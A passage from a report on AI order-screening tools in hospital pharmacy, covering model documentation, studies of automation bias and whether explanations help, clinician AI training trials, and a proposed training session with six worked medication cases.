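| Field | Entry | Pharmacist's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user and use | Pharmacists verifying inpatient orders. Moves orders that may contain a serious error up the queue. Do not use it to release orders without review. | Whether a low score is enough to approve an order (it is not) |
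| Excluded patients | Children, pregnant patients, patients on dialysis, anyone receiving chemotherapy. The screen shows "not assessed". | Which orders to review as if there were no software |
| Training data and dates | 1.2 million orders from two university hospitals, January 2019 to December 2023 | Whether to discount the score for a newer drug or an unfamiliar type of patient |
| Outcome definition | In training: a pharmacist changed or stopped the order within 24 hours. In testing: two senior pharmacists, without seeing the score, judged that it could cause serious harm. | Whether to treat a flag as proof of an error or as a reason to look |
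| Performance by site and subgroup | Here, one flag in nine was right. The model missed 15 of 75 serious errors, 12 of them in patients with reduced kidney function. | How carefully to check an unflagged order |
| Threshold | A flag appears at a score of 30 out of 100. At 20, the model would have missed nine errors instead of 15 but raised 980 flags instead of 540. | Whether to ask the medicines committee for a different setting |
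| Known failures | Assumes normal kidney function if there is no result from the past seven days. Does not read free-text notes or lists of medicines from home. | What to look up before approving |
| Updates | Version 2.1, installed 4 May 2026. Every three months, pharmacists recheck 300 unflagged orders for patients with reduced kidney function. | Whether earlier experience with the tool still applies |
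| Reporting errors | Tell the medication safety pharmacist, who informs the supplier within one working day. Also report any harm through the incident system. | Whom to call after finding a missed error or a harmful flag |

The outcome definition needs particular care. If the training data label an order as wrong only when a pharmacist changed it, every order with an error that pharmacists overlooked is labeled correct, and the model can learn to miss the same errors. Testing the model against an independent review reveals some of these errors, so the page gives the outcome definitions for both training and testing.

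The back of the page could give the results in full:

| Orders tested | Number | Serious errors | Flags | Flags that were right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two university hospitals | 10,000 | 200 | 1,160 | 180 (16%) | 20 (10%) |
| This hospital, all patients | 5,000 | 75 | 540 | 60 (11%) | 15 (20%) |
| This hospital, reduced kidney function | 1,000 | 30 | 150 | 18 (12%) | 12 (40%) |
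| This hospital, everyone else | 4,000 | 45 | 390 | 42 (11%) | 3 (7%) |

A pharmacist could use this model for months without noticing its main weakness, which is that it misses 40% of serious errors in patients with reduced kidney function. At this hospital, its flags are right about equally often whether or not kidney function is reduced. At the invented catch rates used earlier, the pharmacist and model together would catch about 90% of errors in most patients but only 65% in those with reduced kidney function, fewer than the pharmacist would catch alone. The obvious response is to review every order for those patients in full.

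The counts matter as well as the percentages. With only 30 errors in that group, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Reporting only "40%" would make the result look more precise than it is.

Some entries would keep pharmacists from relying on a model for things it cannot do. The model at Sainte-Justine, for example, did not use the dose, so the line "cannot detect a wrong dose" would have been more useful to pharmacists deciding what to check than the model's overall sensitivity.

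### The technical file, the page and the screen

Most of the detail behind that page belongs in a technical file for the people who evaluate software for the hospital. They need the full test results, how missing data is handled, calibration in each group, security arrangements, a history of changes, and enough detail to repeat the tests locally. A completed CHAI card is a reasonable summary of such a file, but it is too long for someone verifying orders.

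The user's page should contain only facts that could change how someone works. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information available inside the software whenever they used it. A link from the order screen would meet that request better than a document on the hospital's intranet. The clinicians also asked for statistical terms they already knew, such as false positives, instead of developers' jargon.

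The reason shown with a recommendation has to concern the individual patient. Suppose the model assumes normal kidney function when a result is missing. The technical file would report how often this happened and how many errors the model missed in those cases, while the page would state the assumption in one sentence. On the order screen, the pharmacist would see "No kidney result since 2 May; model assumed normal function". This message should appear whenever the result is missing, even if the model doesn't flag the order, because a missing result is most dangerous when it prevents a flag. Showing it only in those cases would avoid adding a line to every order.

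Different users may need different explanations. The developers of a tool that predicts deaths in children's intensive care showed nurses and doctors which facts had raised or lowered each child's risk. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* reports that these clinicians found the displays useful but wanted different information depending on their role and their knowledge of predictive models. With a bleeding-risk score, a nurse about to give warfarin may mainly want to know whether the risk has changed since the morning, while a pharmacist may want the laboratory results behind the score.

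### What to record when accepting or rejecting advice

The software can record most of what an investigator would need later: the model's version, the score, the data it used, what appeared on the screen, and what the pharmacist did. Pharmacists shouldn't have to type any of this. They can add the clinical reason, which the software doesn't have.

In the potassium case from the first section, a useful note would be "Above standard maximum; specialist dose for urinary losses; blood potassium checked today; dose kept". If a pharmacist follows a flag, the note might be "Enoxaparin reduced; kidney function confirmed at 24 ml/min; doctor agreed". "Accepted AI recommendation" would be nearly useless, because the next pharmacist couldn't tell what anyone had checked.

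Buttons marked "accept" and "reject" also can't record some decisions accurately. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations for treating sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. Some clinicians followed one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A pharmacist might similarly agree that a drug is unsuitable but choose a different replacement. The log needs a "changed in part" option to record that decision correctly.

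There is a good case for keeping written notes rare. At the invented hospital, 480 of the 540 flags were false. Spending 30 seconds explaining each false flag would take four hours per 5,000 orders, leaving less time to check other orders. A compulsory field can also easily produce a lot of meaningless text, because people find shortcuts. Pharmacists at the nine outpatient pharmacies described earlier chose the first button for nearly nine in ten overrides.

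Requiring a reason only for rejections makes it quicker to accept a recommendation than to reject it, which could increase automation bias while appearing to make staff more accountable. Pharmacists may also write defensively if managers use the notes to assign blame. But a pharmacist who rejected a serious warning for a good reason will want proof of that reason if the patient is later harmed.

It seems reasonable to require a short note when a pharmacist overrides a flag about serious harm, or when following a flag changes a patient's treatment. Routine dismissals of minor flags need only the automatic record. To measure reliance, the hospital could hide the flag on a small random sample of orders until the pharmacist decides, then show it and record any change. The hospital would still need to recheck some unflagged orders.

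### Whether explanations expose bad advice

Supporters of transparency often expect explanations to prevent automation bias, because a user who sees poor reasoning will reject the advice. Explanations could also have no effect or make wrong advice more convincing. Experiments, mostly with doctors, provide some evidence for each possibility.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative test. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately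 biased. A random half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The reported changes from that baseline imply the following accuracies.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Participants lost 11 points with the biased model, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. That gain was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful benefit is still possible, but the experiment gives no good reason to rely on one.

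One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The error was hard to spot because a clinician had to notice that the heat map highlighted bone, realise that bone density has little to do with pneumonia, and infer that the model was using age. A bar chart showing that age contributed heavily to a bleeding-risk score would pose a similar problem, since age can be a good reason for a higher risk.

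Other experiments found little or no effect even with ordinary models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an added explanation, but the last increase was not significant. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations made clinicians more confident in their own decisions but did not seem to change how often they agreed with the AI. The Ohio State annotations, described earlier, did not protect participants from misleading predictions either.

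Some positive results are weaker than they look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. To show that an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers have to include wrong advice and find that participants accept less of it when they see the explanation.

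An explanation can also lead people to agree more or check less when it should do the opposite. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people, who were not recruited as clinicians, to answer difficult medical questions with a language model's help. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong. Participants who saw uncertain words shaded red agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. Those who saw an uncertainty score for each step in the reasoning did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. Participants may have taken the details as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. The Michigan pharmacists who saw histograms had a similar difficulty when the model was certain and wrong.

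In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered 16 questions unaided, then saw a language model's answer and could revise their own. The same model highlighted relevant sentences in the case. To avoid steering the doctors, it did this without access to the answer it had chosen, so the highlighting could not favour that answer. Some of the doctors' reliance on the model was still misplaced. The design cannot separate the effect of the highlighting from that of receiving advice at all.

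Jackson and colleagues found the same mixed results in their review. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as a hospital would want, but they occasionally led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. Clinicians also often could not tell which individual recommendations to trust, so someone who judges a system well overall can still follow its wrong advice for a particular patient.

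These results don't support the claim that transparency prevents automation bias. They better support displaying facts that a user can check quickly and that would look wrong if the advice were wrong, such as "No kidney result since 2 May". A heat map usually doesn't provide such facts. The Shanghai alerts do, by including passages from the package insert, but the study didn't compare them with alerts that lacked those passages. The case for checkable reasons therefore rests partly on the broader link between easy checking and less automation bias.

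### Whether a label would change decisions

Unlike an explanation of a single recommendation, a label describes the patients for whom the score is often wrong. A pharmacist can't learn from it whether today's score is wrong, but one who has read the page for the invented model knows to check the kidney function of a patient whose order has no flag.

Experiments that give clinicians a label or model card and then measure their decisions are hard to find, but researchers have tested labels on patients. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports that patients found prototype labels for a heart device easy to read. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, added value and a clinician's oversight raised their trust most. Whether the validation was internal or external mattered less to them, although external validation is much better evidence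 that the reported performance will hold elsewhere. A label that raises trust could worsen automation bias if the device performs poorly.

Not saying whether a model has been tested may also raise trust in it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* did not tell participating doctors whether the AI had been tested, and suggests that they probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. If so, even a plain statement that nobody has tested the model at this hospital could be worth displaying. The experiment did not compare doctors who received such a statement with doctors who did not.

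Sendak and colleagues note that researchers tested "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms, in several randomised trials before Congress asked the Food and Drug Administration to consider using them. With labels for AI models, the government required the information first, then withdrew the requirement partly because it had seen no evidence of benefit.

A simple trial could test whether the one-page document changes pharmacists' decisions. Researchers could give it to half the pharmacists and ask all of them to review the same orders with the model running. Some unflagged orders would contain dosing errors in patients with reduced kidney function, and others would be sound. If the page works, the pharmacists who received it should catch more of those errors without querying many more of the sound orders. Asking whether they liked the page, or trusted the model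 more after reading it, would not show whether it changed their decisions.

Hospitals don't need to wait for that trial before demanding documentation from suppliers. Their evaluators can use a missed-error rate to reject a model, change its threshold or exclude a group of patients, and those decisions affect every order whether or not the pharmacist on duty has read the documentation.

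## Training programmes and what they achieve

Even after a hospital has evaluated and accepted an AI model, the pharmacist on duty still has to judge each recommendation it makes. Professional bodies have published statements on what pharmacists should know about AI, and universities have started to teach it. Most evaluations of that teaching measure whether people know more about AI or feel more positive about it, and very few measure whether they make better decisions when the AI's advice is wrong.

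### What professional bodies ask for

FIP's 2025 toolkit lists nine competencies for pharmacists: understanding what generative AI can and cannot do, data literacy, ethics and law, critical thinking, communication, continuous learning, teamwork, patient-centred care, and innovation. Most of these are general professional skills that are not specific to AI. The first is the most relevant to over-reliance, since FIP wants pharmacists to know a tool's scope and reliability so that they don't trust it too much. The list does not include a way to test whether someone has these competencies.

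FIP's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, a policy statement of August 2025, recommends practical training, including simulations of real AI applications. It also says that pharmacists "must always supervise and validate any AI process" related to health care. "Validate" could mean checking one recommendation against the chart, which a pharmacist can do. It could also mean measuring a system's errors across many patients, which took thousands of orders at Sainte-Justine and can't be done between prescriptions.

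The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) also issued a statement in 2025. According to HCN, ASHP wants all pharmacy staff to have a basic education in AI that covers data science, ethics, prompt writing and ways to validate decision support. It also expects pharmacists to understand a model's strengths, weaknesses and failure modes. *Pharmacists Are Critical to Ensure Safe, Ethical Integration of AI*, an opinion piece in Pharmacy Times, adds that pharmacists should be ready to override AI when necessary. That is sound advice, but the Korean emergency doctors' responses to alerts showed that willingness to override is only part of the skill.

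Nursing frameworks are more explicit about the risks of trusting AI too little as well as too much. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* warns that nurses may miss valid alerts if they distrust an effective system and act on wrong ones if they accept its output uncritically. It therefore combines general AI literacy with teaching about the limits of AI. *Clinical nurses as digital guardians* describes another framework, N.U.R.S.E.S., under which nurses should recognise benefits such as better decisions and problems such as biased data.

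*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Abdalla, Saad and colleagues, 2025), written for a drug-information network within the American College of Clinical Pharmacy, includes example cases and infographics. These are probably more useful than a list of competencies to someone preparing a lesson. Like the other statements, the paper is expert opinion.

The UK's National Commission made recommendations on staff training, but the Pharmacists' Defence Association's advice to find out where the workflow uses AI is more useful for now. A pharmacist who doesn't know that a model ranked an order can't allow for the model's faults.

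### The user and the specialist

Steven Smoke, a clinical informatics pharmacist, told an ASHP meeting in December 2025 that pharmacists need to know how to work with AI, not how to build it, as Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacists, Don’t Fear AI* (2025) reports. The statements often mix the two kinds of skill. A workable division might look like this:

| Situation | Every pharmacist or nurse | Informatics specialist |
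|---|---|---|
| The system flags an order | Checks the reason against the chart | Measures how many flags are right |
| The system flags nothing | Knows which problems it cannot detect | Has colleagues recheck a sample of unflagged orders |
| The supplier installs a new version | Learns what has changed | Tests it on local patients first |
| Someone suspects an error | Reports it and protects the patient | Finds out whether it affected other patients |

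Specialists also do a lot of work that most users never see. ASHP's separate statement on clinical informatics lists tasks such as keeping data accurate, complete, consistent and current, and using standard terms so that systems can exchange the data. FIP's toolkit adds questions for people choosing a system, such as whether the model is less accurate for some groups of patients and how often the supplier audits it. A pharmacist verifying orders needs the answers to those questions but doesn't need to know how to obtain them.

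Some US pharmacy schools offer training for the specialist role. In *Prescriptions for progress*, Tillman (2025) describes an informatics track with compulsory courses in informatics and analytics at Belmont's pharmacy college in Nashville. Tillman also describes plans for a master's degree in AI at Purdue University.

Job advertisements for AI-related work are a poor guide to what pharmacists in other roles need. *Distilling AI Workforce-Readiness Competencies for U.S. Pharmacists from Job Advertisements* (Malhotra and Cheung, 2026) derived five competencies from the ten US advertisements it found that explicitly asked pharmacists to do such work: evaluating output, understanding systems and workflow, designing prompts and test cases, improving a model's performance, and governance. It sensibly kept 21 ordinary informatics jobs separate, but at least five of the ten advertisements came from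 platforms or recruiters looking for experts to train or evaluate AI models. A pharmacist in a dispensary does not need all the skills of someone who writes test cases for a developer full-time.

### What the courses measured

A course can improve satisfaction, confidence, knowledge or decision-making, and one of these can improve without the others. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria*, students gave AI tools average ratings of 3.57 for ease of learning and 3.61 for clarity. They rated their own ability to deal with incorrect output at 2.68 and to judge whether information was credible at 2.75, both below the midpoint of the scale. A course could easily raise the last two ratings without improving either ability, because students would still be rating themselves.

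Evaluated courses that teach practising pharmacists to judge AI output are hard to find. *Evaluation of a multi-component AI-guided mechanistic reasoning practical in experimental pharmacology* covers 44 students on a professional pharmacy degree, but it is mainly about using AI to teach pharmacology, and the study had no comparison group.

The closest evidence comes from other students, nurses and doctors. *Exploring Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Clinical Care* describes an online module for health-professions students at the University of Miami. *Empowering nursing students during AI era* describes a ten-session course at Sohag University in Egypt. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* compares Romanian hospital nurses with and without training in AI governance. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without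 AI* reports on medical students who worked through cases with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences.

| Outcome measured | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 164 first-year students, Miami | Themselves before the module | 74% of answers right before, 87% after |
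| Knowledge and acceptance of AI | 1,000 nursing students, Egypt | Themselves before the course | Knowledge rose from 15.0 to 30.3 out of 32, acceptance from 67.0 to 122.3 out of 136 |
| Using a warning system according to procedure | 37 trained nurses, Romania | 50 untrained nurses, not randomised | 70.3% of trained nurses did so, 36.0% of untrained |
| Diagnostic accuracy with AI | 185 medical students | Their own answers before using AI | 65 improved, 26 got worse, 94 stayed the same |
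| Diagnostic reasoning with planted errors | 22 trained doctors, Pakistan | 22 trained doctors with unaltered advice | 73.3% with planted errors, 84.9% without |

The Miami students answered the same ten questions twice, so some of their gain may come from having seen them before. They also rated the module from poor to excellent. Such ratings help a teacher improve a course, but students can enjoy a course that doesn't change how they work.

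The Egyptian course raised students' knowledge to 95% of the maximum score and their acceptance of AI from about half of the maximum to 90%. The acceptance scale covered whether students found AI useful and easy to use and whether they intended to use it. The rise in acceptance is worrying because nurses who accept AI more readily may do worse if their hospital buys a poor system, though they will benefit if it buys a good one. The course could also have improved students' ability to tell good output from bad, but the researchers did not test for that.

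The Romanian study is the only one of the five that looked at how qualified nurses used a system in their work. Trained nurses had about four times the odds of following the procedure that untrained nurses had, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 10.5. They were also more likely to report output that did not fit the patient. But the two groups differed in qualifications, how much support they felt they had, and whether their wards provided audit feedback. A well-run ward might both send its nurses on courses and make sure they follow procedure. The analysis covered only 87 of the 311 nurses on the wards, and following a procedure does not guarantee the right decision about a patient.

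AI improved the medical students' accuracy on average, especially among those who had done badly without it. Both students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. Students therefore can't tell from feeling influenced by the AI whether it improved their answers. The paper recommends teaching the limits of AI together with practice on cases.

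### Trained doctors with wrong advice

Qazi's trial comes closest to testing what training should achieve. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and were free to ignore the recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations containing deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

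MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's register entry, says the errors were subtle but trained doctors should have been able to spot them. Doctors named three possible diagnoses for each patient, with findings for and against each, then chose the most likely and suggested up to three next steps. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned nine, and each plausible diagnosis on the initial list earned one. A doctor who followed the model to the wrong final diagnosis could therefore lose far more points than one who overlooked a finding.

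After adjustment, the planted errors lowered the average score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, doctors given the planted errors scored 76.1% and the others scored 90.5%. The difference after adjustment was 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the altered group still received unaltered advice on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the doctors who didn't consult it were unaffected, the gap on the altered cases among those who did would be about 40 points. Both estimates are rough, but they reflect the possible effect of reading a wrong answer better than the 14-point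 average gap does.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. The trained doctors lost 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 under the same conditions, the course prevented nearly half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only eight, it made matters worse, perhaps by giving doctors too much confidence that they could spot errors.

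The trial also had no group without AI. On the three altered cases, one group had wrong advice and the other had mostly right advice, so the gap between them combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, which included cases without alerts, both effects were substantial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* is therefore good evidence that trained doctors' performance depends on the quality of the advice, but weaker evidence that they would have done better without it.

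To measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course before or after the test, and to receive sound or altered advice. They could then compare how much worse doctors did with altered advice when they had taken the course and when they had not. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial, also cannot isolate the effect of training, because all 60 of its doctors had AI training.

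### Methods that might work better

In practice cases, a trainer can plant three dangerous errors in half an hour and explain each one straight away, whereas a pharmacist at work may wait weeks for such an error and may never learn that they missed it. The Michigan pharmacists adjusted their trust after feedback, but that does not show they became better at spotting the next error. According to MedPath, the doctors in Qazi's trial also had to have hands-on practice in evaluating a language model's output, but the entry doesn't mention planted errors or feedback.

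A training session in which every AI recommendation is wrong could teach pharmacists to reject them all. To discourage that, the trainer needs to include sound recommendations and mark pharmacists down for rejecting them.

Another method is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, asked 50 US doctors about the treatment of a patient with chest pain, then showed them GPT-4's advice and let them reconsider. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. This design suits training well because it distinguishes people who never knew the answer from people who changed a correct one. It is less clear that committing first protects people from abandoning correct answers, since the general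 practitioners in Goddard's study did so and still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

At work, recording an assessment before seeing the software's recommendation would also use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. A pharmacist with half a minute for each order can't write a full assessment every time, though it could be worthwhile for a few high-risk medicines.

Teaching the known failures of a particular system seems more promising than a general warning. Lyell's students received a general warning and still usually followed the false alerts. A pharmacist who learns that the software assumes normal kidney function when there is no recent result knows which orders to check and what to look up. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of instruction in pharmacists, so the case for specific teaching rests on this reasoning. Specific teaching also covers only known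 failures, and pharmacists might become too relaxed about everything else.

When nobody has studied a tool's failures locally, Smoke suggests asking whether it predicts something or generates new material, and how close its output is to the patient. Forecasting a pharmacy's stock needs is predictive and far from the patient, while drafting a note for a patient's record is generative and much closer. The answers give a quick idea of how much checking to do, but a predictive tool is not necessarily safer, as the Epic sepsis model showed.

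People forget what they learn, and suppliers change their software, so a single course is unlikely to be enough. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*, nurses who attended AI training four or five times a year had the highest AI literacy, and those who attended three times or fewer had the lowest. Refresher training may explain the difference, but nurses who are already interested in AI may attend more often, and better-resourced hospitals may offer more sessions. The result is also not evidence that five general talks a year would stop staff from approving bad orders.

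A refresher would probably do more good if it used real errors from the pharmacist's own system. A hospital that rechecks a sample of unflagged orders will find some errors that the software missed. Each month, it could show pharmacists one or two of these, without names, ask what they would have done, and then give the answer. A short session would also help after a software update, since the new version may have fixed some old failures and introduced others.

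### Changing the task instead

Training relies on pharmacists remembering to check during long stretches when nearly everything is fine, whereas a change to the screen works every time they open an order, including at the end of a night shift.

The best evidence for this comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. All had AI training and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and the average rating from three other language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

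Unlike Qazi's trial, this one shows what the two cues added, because the comparison group had the same kind of training and advice without them. It doesn't show which cue helped. The published result also combines correct and altered advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rejecting errors and how much from accepting good recommendations.

The traffic light may also work less well outside an experiment. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors into the recommendations, and other language models may detect such errors fairly easily. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a patient's notes are misleading, similar models could well make the same one and show a green light. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on mistakes of this kind before relying on it.

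Some changes to the task don't need a second model, such as showing the latest kidney result beside the order or giving pharmacists more time for orders that the software is known to handle poorly. These changes may help more than another hour of teaching when pharmacists already know what to check but don't have the time. They won't help someone who can see the kidney result but doesn't know that the dose is wrong for it.

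### A 60-minute session

The session below is an untested proposal. It uses the invented order-screening model from the one-page document described earlier. The model assumes normal kidney function if there is no result from the past seven days, and it does not read free-text notes or lists of medicines from home. For this exercise, it either suggests a change to an order or shows "No problem found".

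By the end of training, each pharmacist should be able to name these failures, find the chart entry that shows whether a recommendation is right, and accept sound advice without calling the prescriber unnecessarily.

In the first ten minutes, the pharmacists read the one-page document, and the trainer explains how often a flag is right at this hospital and what it means when there is no flag. The pharmacists then work alone on six cases, with four minutes for each. The order and the model's advice are on the front sheet. The patient's weight, kidney results, clinical notes, current medicines and medicines from home are on separate sheets, face down, and the pharmacists tick each sheet they turn over. The trainer tells them that some of the advice is wrong, but not how much of it.

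| Case | Order | Advice shown | Correct decision | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation, patient aged 84 | Reduce to 2.5 mg twice daily | Ask for the lower dose | Weight is 52 kg; age and low weight together call for the lower dose |
| 2 | Dabigatran 150 mg twice daily | No problem found | Query the order | Creatinine clearance was 22 ml/min nine days ago, with no result since |
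| 3 | Paracetamol 1 g four times daily | Duplicate therapy; stop one | Ask to stop one | The patient is taking co-codamol, which also contains paracetamol |
| 4 | High-dose co-trimoxazole | Dose above the usual maximum; reduce | Keep the dose | The notes say it is for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which needs a high dose; kidney function is normal |
| 5 | Simvastatin 20 mg at night | No problem found | Approve the order | The patient takes amlodipine, but 20 mg is within the limit for the combination |
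| 6 | Azathioprine at the usual dose | No problem found | Query the order | The patient takes allopurinol at home, which can make azathioprine toxic |

A trainer should check the doses against local guidance before using the cases. The advice is right in cases 1, 3 and 5. It is wrong in cases 2, 4 and 6 because of failures listed in the document. Case 3 is included because pharmacists see so many outdated duplicate alerts that they may dismiss a correct one.

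The group reviews the answers for the next 20 minutes. For each case, the trainer asks for a show of hands, gives the correct decision and holds up the sheet that supports it. In the last six minutes, each pharmacist writes down which unflagged orders they will check in full from now on, and the group compares lists.

The trainer gives each pharmacist two scores. Over-reliance is the number of wrong recommendations they followed, out of three, and under-reliance is the number of right recommendations they rejected, also out of three. A single total would not distinguish a pharmacist who follows all the advice from one who rejects it all, because each makes three correct decisions out of six. A pharmacist who stops the co-trimoxazole altogether in case 4 has made a clinical error but has not followed the advice, and the trainer should record that separately.

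The ticked sheets help explain the scores. A pharmacist who approves the dabigatran without turning over the kidney results needs to practise checking. One who reads the results and still approves the order needs to learn about kidney dosing, and more teaching about AI would do little to help.

Three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice are too few to judge an individual, and the scores should not go into anyone's appraisal. Pooled scores are more useful, since 12 pharmacists would make 36 decisions of each kind. Half of the recommendations are wrong, far more than at work, and four minutes per case is much longer than most orders get. A good score therefore shows that pharmacists can judge the advice when they are alert and have time, but not that they will do so during a busy shift.

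A hospital could test the session by randomly choosing half of its pharmacists to attend first. A month later, before the other half attend, everyone would do six new cases. If the session helps, those who attended should follow fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. With 12 pharmacists in each half, the hospital could distinguish only a large improvement from chance, such as pharmacists following a quarter of the wrong recommendations instead of half. Several hospitals using the same cases could detect a smaller improvement, and they would have the untrained comparison group that Qazi's trial lacked.
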